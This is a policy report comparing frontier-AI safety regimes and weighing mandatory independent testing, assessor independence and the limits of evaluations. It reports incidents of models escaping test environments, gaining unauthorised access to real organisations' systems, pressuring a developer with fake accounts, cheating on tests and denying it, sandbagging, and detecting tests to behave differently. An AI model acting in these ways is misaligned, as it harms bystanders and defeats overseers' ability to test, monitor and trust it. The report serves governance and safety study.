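China's system is much closer to an approval regime. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. In practice, officials test the model before the company can launch. But the assessment mostly covers the model's output. The technical standard lists 31 kinds of risk, many of them political, and requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, including those it uses internally.

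China therefore shows that a government can require approval without stopping its companies from building strong models. But its experience is not evidence that approval prevents catastrophes, because a chatbot that avoids every politically forbidden subject could still be good at breaking into power grids.

### The White House Accord

The American federal government has preferred agreements to laws. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). At the launch, the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

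The accord had no dates until December. The companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have now agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are also to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

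The companies have agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year, which is sooner than any of the state laws require. Illinois will not require an auditor until 2028. But there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, and they are due to be hired a month before the standards they would presumably check the companies against are due. If a company hired a small firm on 31 December, gave it little access and released a new model the next day, it could still claim to have met the deadline.

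There is also no penalty for missing it. The companies have reasons to comply anyway, since none will want to be the one that embarrassed the president, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the accord binding. Two Democratic senators, Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, had introduced a bill five days before the signing. According to Mills, the bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. The accord may be working partly because the companies fear something stricter, and if so, its success is not good evidence that a law is unnecessary.

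### British testing by agreement

Britain is the best test of voluntary checks because it has used them longest and with the most expertise. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November 2023 and tests models before and after release, with their developers' consent. In October 2025, an MP asked what effect compulsory pre-release testing would have. A technology minister replied that AISI had tested more than 30 models (Narayan 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*).

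That is a lot of testing for a body that cannot compel anyone to cooperate. But the figure does not separate tests before release from tests afterwards, or show how many models AISI wanted to test but could not. In 2024 the Commons science committee was concerned by reports that developers had not given the institute access to some models before release, despite agreeing to do so at the Bletchley Park summit the year before (Computer Weekly).

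The arrangement faced a harder test in the summer of 2026, when agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself did things their operators had not intended. Narayan, by then the minister for AI, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that one agent had used a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through channels that nobody had meant them to have.

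Narayan said that existing best practice, together with comprehensive monitoring, "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". He meant this partly as reassurance, but it also weakens the case for relying on voluntary good practice, because organisations that know more about these dangers than almost anyone did not take all the available precautions. AISI's own accident should also concern supporters of a mandate. An independent assessor that runs dangerous tests needs good security as much as a developer does, and a law that led to more assessors would create more places where such a test could go wrong.

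The British government has responded mainly by strengthening defences. It has committed £115 million to AI biosecurity and a team that can respond to incidents involving agents, and its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make health, energy and transport services manage their cyber risks. These measures are sensible, but they can only partly substitute for controlling the models. Narayan told Parliament that in each of the summer's incidents, the affected organisations had met the cybersecurity standards that applied to them.

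Narayan has become less definite about new laws. In April, an MP asked him about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. He replied that regulators should deal with nearly all AI when people use it (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). In September, the chair of the Commons science committee asked in a letter whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month, Narayan (2026) wrote to another committee that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He has not announced a power to make developers submit to testing.

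### Ten gaps in the British system

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has now concluded that the voluntary approach is inadequate. It began its inquiry on 13 October by hearing former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, followed by AISI and government officials, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

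The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) followed on 18 November and identified ten gaps:

1. The government has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. It has no statutory power to get access to models.
3. Nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims.
4. Controls on training, containment and internal use before release are insufficient.
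5. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release.
6. They do not have to report incidents.
7. The government cannot restrict or halt the deployment of a model.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights.
9. People harmed by AI have inadequate means of redress.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The committee called AISI's work "invaluable" but objected that AISI is not a regulator. The committee added that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to a new model before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and the company disagree about whether a model is safe.

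The last of these is the main reason for a power to stop releases. Suppose AISI finds that a model's safeguards against bioweapons requests fail after two days of attacks, and the developer thinks lasting two days is good enough. More testing will not settle this, because they agree on the facts and disagree about how much risk is acceptable. At present the developer decides. The committee thinks a government accountable to Parliament must have the final say.

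The committee also thinks stronger rules would help the economy, because people and businesses will adopt AI widely only if they trust it. Sookman doubted the same "trust premium" in Canada, but the committee's argument for the power to stop a release does not depend on it. A more serious problem is that American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law, as the committee acknowledges. It is asking for more evidence on a global convention, and it also calls for a duty on developers to prevent harm, a digital rights framework and criminal penalties for misuse.

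SB 53 partly fills the ten gaps, in incident reporting, whistleblowers and evidence before release, but it gives the state no power to test a model or to stop one. The EU can do both, but it requires independent verification only through a voluntary code, and its authority over internal deployment is in doubt. An Illinois-style audit would check whether a developer was following its own policy, but the developer would still decide which risks were acceptable.

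### The regimes compared

The table includes Illinois for comparison.

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Who has to comply | Outside assessor | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | Not required, but the Commission can appoint one | Yes, though developers need no prior approval |
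| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Companies that sign | Tests the model, with two exceptions | Only through the act |
| California, SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Would have audited compliance every year | A court could have ordered it |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | Not required, but the developer must disclose any role | No |
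| New York, RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | Not required | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, audits from 2028 | Similar to SB 53 | Audits compliance every year | No |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026, no fines for at least a year | Developers above 10²⁶ operations that meet other conditions | Not required | The ministry can order a company to correct a breach |
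| China, generative AI rules | In force since August 2023 | Providers of certain public services | Officials test the model, mostly for content | Yes, before launch |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, auditors due by 31 December | Six companies | Auditor, with no date to finish | No |
| British testing | Voluntary since 2023 | Developers that agree | AISI tests the model | No |

No Western government in the table requires an outsider to test a frontier model before release. The closest any comes is a code that developers can decline to sign. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) found a wider problem when it reviewed public information on 24 countries for the World Internet Conference, a body based in China. Most of the countries had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had relatively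 stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### What has changed in practice

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many frontier releases had an outside assessment. The best available figure is AISI's count of more than 30 models tested, but we can't calculate a share without the total number of releases. AISI would have tested about half of them if developers released 60 comparable models in those two years, but only about a tenth if they released 300. SB 53 should make the share easier to work out, because it requires large developers to disclose the extent of outside involvement each time they release a new frontier model. Giving researchers this data is a real achievement for a transparency law.

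Outside testing has led developers to fix security flaws. Besides the cases Brundage and colleagues mention, OpenAI reported in September 2025 that America's testing institute had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. Together, the flaws let an attacker take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. No law required any of this, and it is the strongest evidence for voluntary testing. But the flaws were easy to fix, and OpenAI wanted them fixed. There is no known case in which a voluntary tester persuaded an unwilling developer to hold back a profitable model for months.

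Disclosure has allowed outsiders to identify possible violations. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared OpenAI's published framework with its release of a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. It alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by not applying the safeguards its framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. SB 53 allows California's attorney general to take OpenAI to court over what would otherwise be only an alleged broken promise, but no public enforcement action is known. The dispute also shows the advantage a developer gains by writing the rule that a regulator must later interpret.

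A developer with $20 billion in annual turnover could face an EU fine of up to $600 million, but at most $1 million for a violation of SB 53. The smaller fine might not be enough to make the developer delay a release, even briefly.

The EU is the only Western authority known to have used formal powers over frontier safety. So far it has requested information and opened investigations, but it has not announced a fine, a restriction or a recall. Four months is too short to conclude that it never will. Privacy regulators have shown that a power to stop a service can work quickly. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check. The changes were modest, but OpenAI had to make them to resume service in Italy.

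The incidents of summer 2026 happened while SB 53 was in force and developers already had duties under the EU act. These laws therefore do not reliably prevent accidents during internal testing, though an assessment only at release would not have prevented the incidents either. It is harder to know how many accidents the laws have prevented, because nobody records the accidents a developer avoids by improving its security before publishing a framework. California's emergency office must start publishing annual summaries of reported incidents in January 2027, but it will combine the reports and will not name the companies involved.

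## Whether tests can show that a model is dangerous

A law that requires safety assessments is limited by the tests assessors have. Even an independent assessor with full legal powers will miss a danger that no known test detects, and a regulator needs evidence before it stops a release. David Krueger's claim that existing tests can show danger but not safety is mostly right, and it matters much more for some kinds of law than for others.

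### What success and failure prove

Suppose testers ask a model to break into a practice network. If it gets in, it can break into networks of that kind. If it doesn't, it may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it poor tools or stopped too early, and a more patient criminal might get a better result. The model may also have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

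Sometimes the test itself is faulty. In July 2026, Britain's AISI gave several models a series of hacking challenges. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that some of the instructions mistakenly prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution. A model that obeyed those instructions could have failed no matter how good it was at hacking.

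A model's success on a test also needs checking. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI gave hacking tasks to five frontier models and checked whether they broke the rules. Every one of them did, and most refused to own up when questioned. A model that finds the answer in a file the testers forgot to delete has not shown that it can break into anything, so someone has to read the record of what it did. Testers can usually do this within days, but ruling out every innocent explanation for a failure is much harder.

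### How many clean runs are enough

Some dangers come from what a model occasionally does rather than what it can do. An agent might follow its instructions thousands of times and then attack a stranger's computer. Testers estimate how often this happens by running many trials and counting the attacks.

If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough clean runs in a row that a model failing at that rate would produce them less than 5% of the time, which takes about 3 ÷ *p* runs. That means about 3,000 clean runs for a rate of one in 1,000, as in the drug trial described earlier, and about 30,000 for one in 10,000.

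Even 30,000 clean runs may not be very reassuring. If people give the model 10 million tasks a day, a failure rate just under one in 10,000 would mean almost 1,000 failures a day. To show that there would be fewer than one failure a day, testers would need about 30 million clean runs. At $10 each, these would cost $300 million, comparable to the cost of developing a leading system.

Testers can easily miss a rare failure. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests and found six in which its Claude models had gone onto the open internet and gained access to real organisations' systems, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned"*. At that rate, about one run in 23,500, an assessor who ran 1,000 similar trials would have a 96% chance of seeing no such failure. The assessor would need about 70,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

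But those failures could happen only when a mistake had connected the model to the internet. In AISI's July tests, which deliberately gave the models internet access, Claude Mythos 5 went outside its permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five. The two rates are not directly comparable because the models and tasks differed. Even so, the gap is a reason not to assume that a low failure rate in one setting will hold in another.

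### Models that recognise a test

The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may adapt their answers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

Suppose a model misbehaves in one real task in 100, but recognises 99 tests out of 100 and behaves perfectly in those. It then misbehaves in only one test in 10,000. Testers who run 3,000 trials have a 74% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. If they see none, they would report, with 95% confidence, that the model misbehaves in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks, when the true rate is ten times that. If the model recognised every test, no number of trials would reveal the problem.

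After the July incident, Anthropic and AISI both tested newer models in similar situations and found much less of the same misbehaviour. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have helped, while AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised that they were being tested. More tests of the same kind would not distinguish between these explanations, because both predict little misbehaviour.

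AISI's investigators also recreated the original incident in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The investigators found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to believe it is in a simulation. This is sensible, because a model that will attack whenever it can persuade itself that nobody is real is dangerous. Good behaviour deserves much less weight when the model suspects it is being tested.

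Assessors can partly guard against sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose, by making tests more realistic, since inconsistent data or odd replies from software can give a test away. They can also read the model's reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. METR did this before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, using another AI to review the text. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that the review helped it conclude that GPT-5 was probably not sandbagging, and also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. This is the best published answer to sandbagging, but it works only if the model's reasoning is informative and the developer answers honestly.

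Reading a model's reasoning may not work for much longer. On 2 December, AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026), based on its tests of models before release. It found that several properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute anticipated, according to the accompanying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). This is a serious problem for a mandate, because monitoring is also the main way to catch problems in real use that the tests missed.

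### Tests that have become too easy

Once a model passes nearly all of a test, the test can no longer measure the limit of the model's ability. METR measures ability by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task can take a skilled person before the model's success rate falls to about half.

In early 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the interval was so wide because the model could complete nearly all the available tasks. If a law had required stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 20 hours, METR could not have told a regulator whether Claude Opus 4.6 needed them.

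METR published a harder set of tasks in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that time horizons are still doubling about every 3.6 months. It also notes that most of the new set's human completion times are estimates, and that only a few tasks, such as designing a useful experiment, call for judgment. Tasks of that kind are among the most important for working out whether AI could automate its own development.

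Properly measuring how long people take on the tasks would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million. AI cannot yet do much of this work. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

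The trend in models' scores is more reliable than the individual scores. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a writer using the name ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3. Regulators can therefore be fairly confident that models are improving quickly, but they know much less about how capable a particular model is, which they would need to know to enforce a law that imposes duties at a precise level of ability.

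Tests can also exaggerate ability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared forecasts based on METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on the work their models do inside the companies. He found that when models had to succeed 80% of the time, the forecast task lengths were 33 and 41 times the companies' figures. This is a good reason to doubt that AI can already replace a researcher. It is less reassuring about hacking, because an attacker can try a hundred times and needs to succeed only once.

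### When a test does the harm

Assessors often test a model with its safeguards off and with the tools a real attacker would have, so a mistake can cause the kind of accident they are trying to prevent.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four of the company's cybersecurity tests that went wrong in this way, all built by the same outside partner. The partner's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet, and Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. As is standard in such tests, the models were running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released products.

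Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 records of test runs. That search missed some runs with internet access, and the company didn't discover the fourth incident, which happened in January, until August. It then scanned roughly 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents to the company's operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

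Anthropic's first search missed an incident, even though the company had every record, strong reasons to look and some of the best tools available. An outside assessor with a few weeks and a sample of the records might well do worse, which is worrying for supporters of a mandate.

AISI caught its own accident much sooner. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of working out what had happened, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a software developer unconnected to the test into accepting malicious code. The developer never approved it, and AISI's investigation found no real harm.

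The institute then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It resumed most of its work around the end of September, after restricting internet access, monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidering how it designs them (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, AISI, 2026). If a Canadian law approved only one assessor and set a fixed deadline for each assessment, a similar two-month pause would make those deadlines hard to meet.

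Safer tests may also be less informative. AISI has since used an AI to simulate an entire network and the people on it, so that nothing the tested model does can reach the real world. This protects bystanders, but it may make it easier for the model to detect that it is being tested. Assessors will often have to choose between that risk and the risk of hurting someone.

### Decisions that tests have changed

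Despite these weaknesses, tests have led developers to take steps they would rather have avoided. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The Associated Press reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour (*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont, 2026).

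This is the clearest known case of safety tests stopping the release of a frontier model. OpenAI only had to find more deception than it was willing to accept, not prove how often GPT-6.1 Astra would deceive its users or in what circumstances. OpenAI may have had other motives, because the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington. But it could have pleased the White House in less expensive ways than withholding a finished model.

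Tests also changed how OpenAI handled an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. In August, early evidence suggested that the model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited this evidence and the Hugging Face break-in as signs of growing risk. By September, further tests had convinced the company that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The policy therefore required stronger safeguards (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*).

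AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before release, in simulations with the model's cyber filters turned off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI released it anyway, which may have been reasonable because the filters exist to block such attacks. But OpenAI set the standard for both models and decided that only one met it, and nobody outside the company had the authority to overrule that decision.

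### Whether weak tests are a reason to wait

If assessors cannot show that a model is safe, a law that makes them certify safety will produce certificates that mean very little. On this view, Canada should wait until the science is better. AISI's position partly supports this argument. After three years of testing frontier models, AISI says that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and it wants to develop best practice that could later inform formal standards. It writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, 2026) that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". However, ministers and Parliament decide whether to create a mandate, so AISI's restraint is weak evidence that one would be premature.

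Waiting also means testing much more capable models. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two.

Supporters of a mandate reply that it would bring in money for better tests. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance that an audit could provide, and the best current practice reaches only the lowest. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and developers to fund the research that would make them so. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can easily afford a million to measure how long people take on new tasks, but it has little commercial reason to pay for a test that might mainly delay its product.

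A mandate could also create a market for bad tests. A developer required to buy an assessment will be tempted to buy the cheapest one the law accepts. The money will go towards better tests only if someone other than the developer can reject weak ones. Public funding is an alternative, and AISI has built much of its expertise without the power to compel developers. Canada could use the extra $50 million for its own institute in the same way, whether or not it passes a law.

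The case for waiting is therefore strong if the law would treat passing a test as proof of safety. It is much weaker if the law would require tests and make someone act on the dangers they find, because tests can already find some dangers.

### How reliable the tests need to be for each kind of law

If one new model in ten is dangerous, and a test catches 60% of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones, then 57% of the models it flags are dangerous. Of the models that pass, 4.5% are also dangerous.

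With these invented numbers, the test is well worth having. A regulator would have good reason to hold back a flagged model while assessors looked more closely, although banning it permanently on this evidence would be wrong almost half the time. If a model passes, the estimated chance that it is dangerous falls by more than half, to 4.5%. But nobody would accept that risk from a nuclear reactor, so the test would be useless for a law that requires proof of safety.

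| Legal duty | What the tests have to do | Whether current tests are good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety policy | Very little, though the policy's thresholds mean nothing if no test can detect a breach | Yes |
| Assess the model and report the results | Find some dangers, with the limits of the tests stated in the report | Yes |
| Obtain an independent assessment | Give results that a second team could reproduce, with a record of what the assessors did not try | Mostly, if the report does not claim to prove safety |
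| Stop a release when there is evidence of danger | Produce few false alarms, and evidence strong enough to survive a court challenge | For some dangers, including hacking |
| Approve a release only with proof of safety | Set a reliable upper limit on rare failures in real use | No |

Tests are also more reliable for some dangers than for others. Assessors can check directly whether a model broke into a practice network. Biology trials are slower and, as Anthropic found, can give ambiguous results. Parliament could let a regulator block a model based on hacking tests now, but at first require only independent trials and confidential reports for biology. The regulator would then need a separate rule for ambiguous biology results, because a model could be harmless in one field and dangerous in the other.

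## Whether assessors can be independent

A developer can get a favourable safety assessment without asking anyone to lie. Suppose a model's safety is debatable, and any honest assessor has a 30% chance of passing it. If someone else picks the developer's only assessor, the model has a 30% chance of passing. If the developer can consult five assessors, who judge separately, and publish only the report it likes best, the chance rises to 83%.

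Payment creates a slower kind of pressure, because an assessor that wants another contract has a reason not to upset the client. Brundage and colleagues blame the audit failures at the American energy company Enron and the German payments company Wirecard on auditors that earned most of their revenue from a few large clients. That doesn't quite fit Enron, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000. This was a small share of Andersen's revenue but mattered a great deal to the Houston partners who managed the account, so a big firm can have the same problem as a small one.

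Developers also control what assessors can access, how long they have and what they can publish. An assessor with two weeks and no way to switch off a model's filters may truthfully report that it found no problems. If it does find one, the developer may be able to stop it from telling anyone.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with assessors. Assessors needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing their research. The contract terms were also confidential, so an assessor whose report OpenAI had blocked might not have been free to say so. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and that payment never depended on the results. METR and Apollo Research, another evaluator, both published reports after such reviews.

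### What an assessor can conclude at each level

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to show readers how far they can rely on an audit. The levels differ mainly in how much the assessor sees and how much it has to take on trust.

| Level | What the assessor gets | What it can conclude | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months with several versions of a model, including its reasoning, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Whether one system shows certain dangers, assuming the company's information is true | Yes |
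| 2, moderate | At least several months, partial access to the model's internal workings, test logs, unredacted safety cases and staff interviews | Whether the company ran its tests as described and follows its policies, though it could still miss fraud | Expected by mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years, full access to every model, and authority to examine any area of concern | How risky the company as a whole is, with some protection against deliberate deception | Not yet |
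| 4, very high | Continuous checks on models, computing hardware and management | The same, with significant deception ruled out | Not yet |

For example, a developer might claim that it monitors all its internal agents. At level 1, the assessor would read a description of the monitoring and perhaps interview the people in charge. At level 2, it could examine a sample of logs and ask staff in other departments what really happens. At level 3, it could pick any system and look for agents that the monitoring misses. At level 4, it would also account for the company's chips, because a secret model would need chips to run.

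Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own tests and criteria. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Its board, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted copy. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and people moving between auditing and the industry would have to wait before starting the new job.

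The levels measure access better than independence, because an assessor with full access to a company could still worry about losing it as a client.

### METR staff inside Anthropic

In October 2026, six METR employees started working in Anthropic's offices, using company equipment and internal tools (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). Anthropic calls their access "employee-like". According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

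On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable concern, and METR was allowed to say that there were redactions and to list the important evidence it could not discuss. But METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers have to trust METR's interpretation because they can't see that evidence.

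METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, had warned about this in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A financial auditor can give a short opinion because accountants broadly agree on how to count money, but an AI assessor's opinion is worth much less without the evidence behind it.

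METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found in a review that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator that simply wanted to please Anthropic would have written neither review. However, neither is known to have prevented a release, so they are little evidence of what would happen if METR's findings threatened a very profitable model.

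The blogger SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is no real check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

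Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The access is similar, but the comparison is misleading about power, because a bank can't remove its supervisor and an AI company can revoke an evaluator's access. METR deserves credit for being open about its ties, and some ties are hard to avoid in such a small field. A law could stop companies from revoking access much more easily than it could eliminate personal ties between evaluators and company staff.

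Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it has partnered with Anthropic since December 2025 to sell services built on Claude. A bad finding about Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales.

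### OpenAI's four pilots

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was pleased with the choice of assessors but agreed that OpenAI had still not kept the promise.

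Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public account of the terms on which an outside assessor works with an AI developer. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' reasoning, selected tests and many records of earlier runs. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and decides whether to grant any further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

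Transluce is not taking payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the equipment and workspace. Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI sees the report early and can ask for redactions. Disputes go to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete findings.

The most worrying term bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found that an unreleased model was deceiving OpenAI's staff, the safety committee would learn of it but the public would not. The restriction could cover an accident like the Hugging Face break-in.

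Apollo Research had more time and people. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo sent a team of six for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them. Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, and OpenAI agreed. This is a real improvement on the contracts of a year earlier.

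| Arrangement | Access | Developer's power over publication | Can the assessor describe the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contracts, published in 2025 | Usually models meant for release, with more when OpenAI thought it necessary | Written approval required | The terms were confidential |
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like | Redaction, but no veto | Yes |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks | Redaction, and no results on internal-only models | Yes |
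| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Training, testing and internal use, within agreed limits, for four months | Redaction of confidential information | Yes |

OpenAI can also ask its embedded assessors to delay publication. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the principles for outside assessors that OpenAI published in September included time to fix findings before they become public. A delay makes sense when a report describes a security flaw that criminals could use, but a developer could also use it to launch a product before damaging findings come out. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw and then publish, whether or not the company is ready. A fixed limit would suit AI assessments too, perhaps with a rule that the developer cannot release the model in the meantime.

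### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors learn a lot from talking to a developer's staff, who know which tests the company skipped and which documents to ask for. An argument at OpenAI in October showed that these conversations may be risky for staff.

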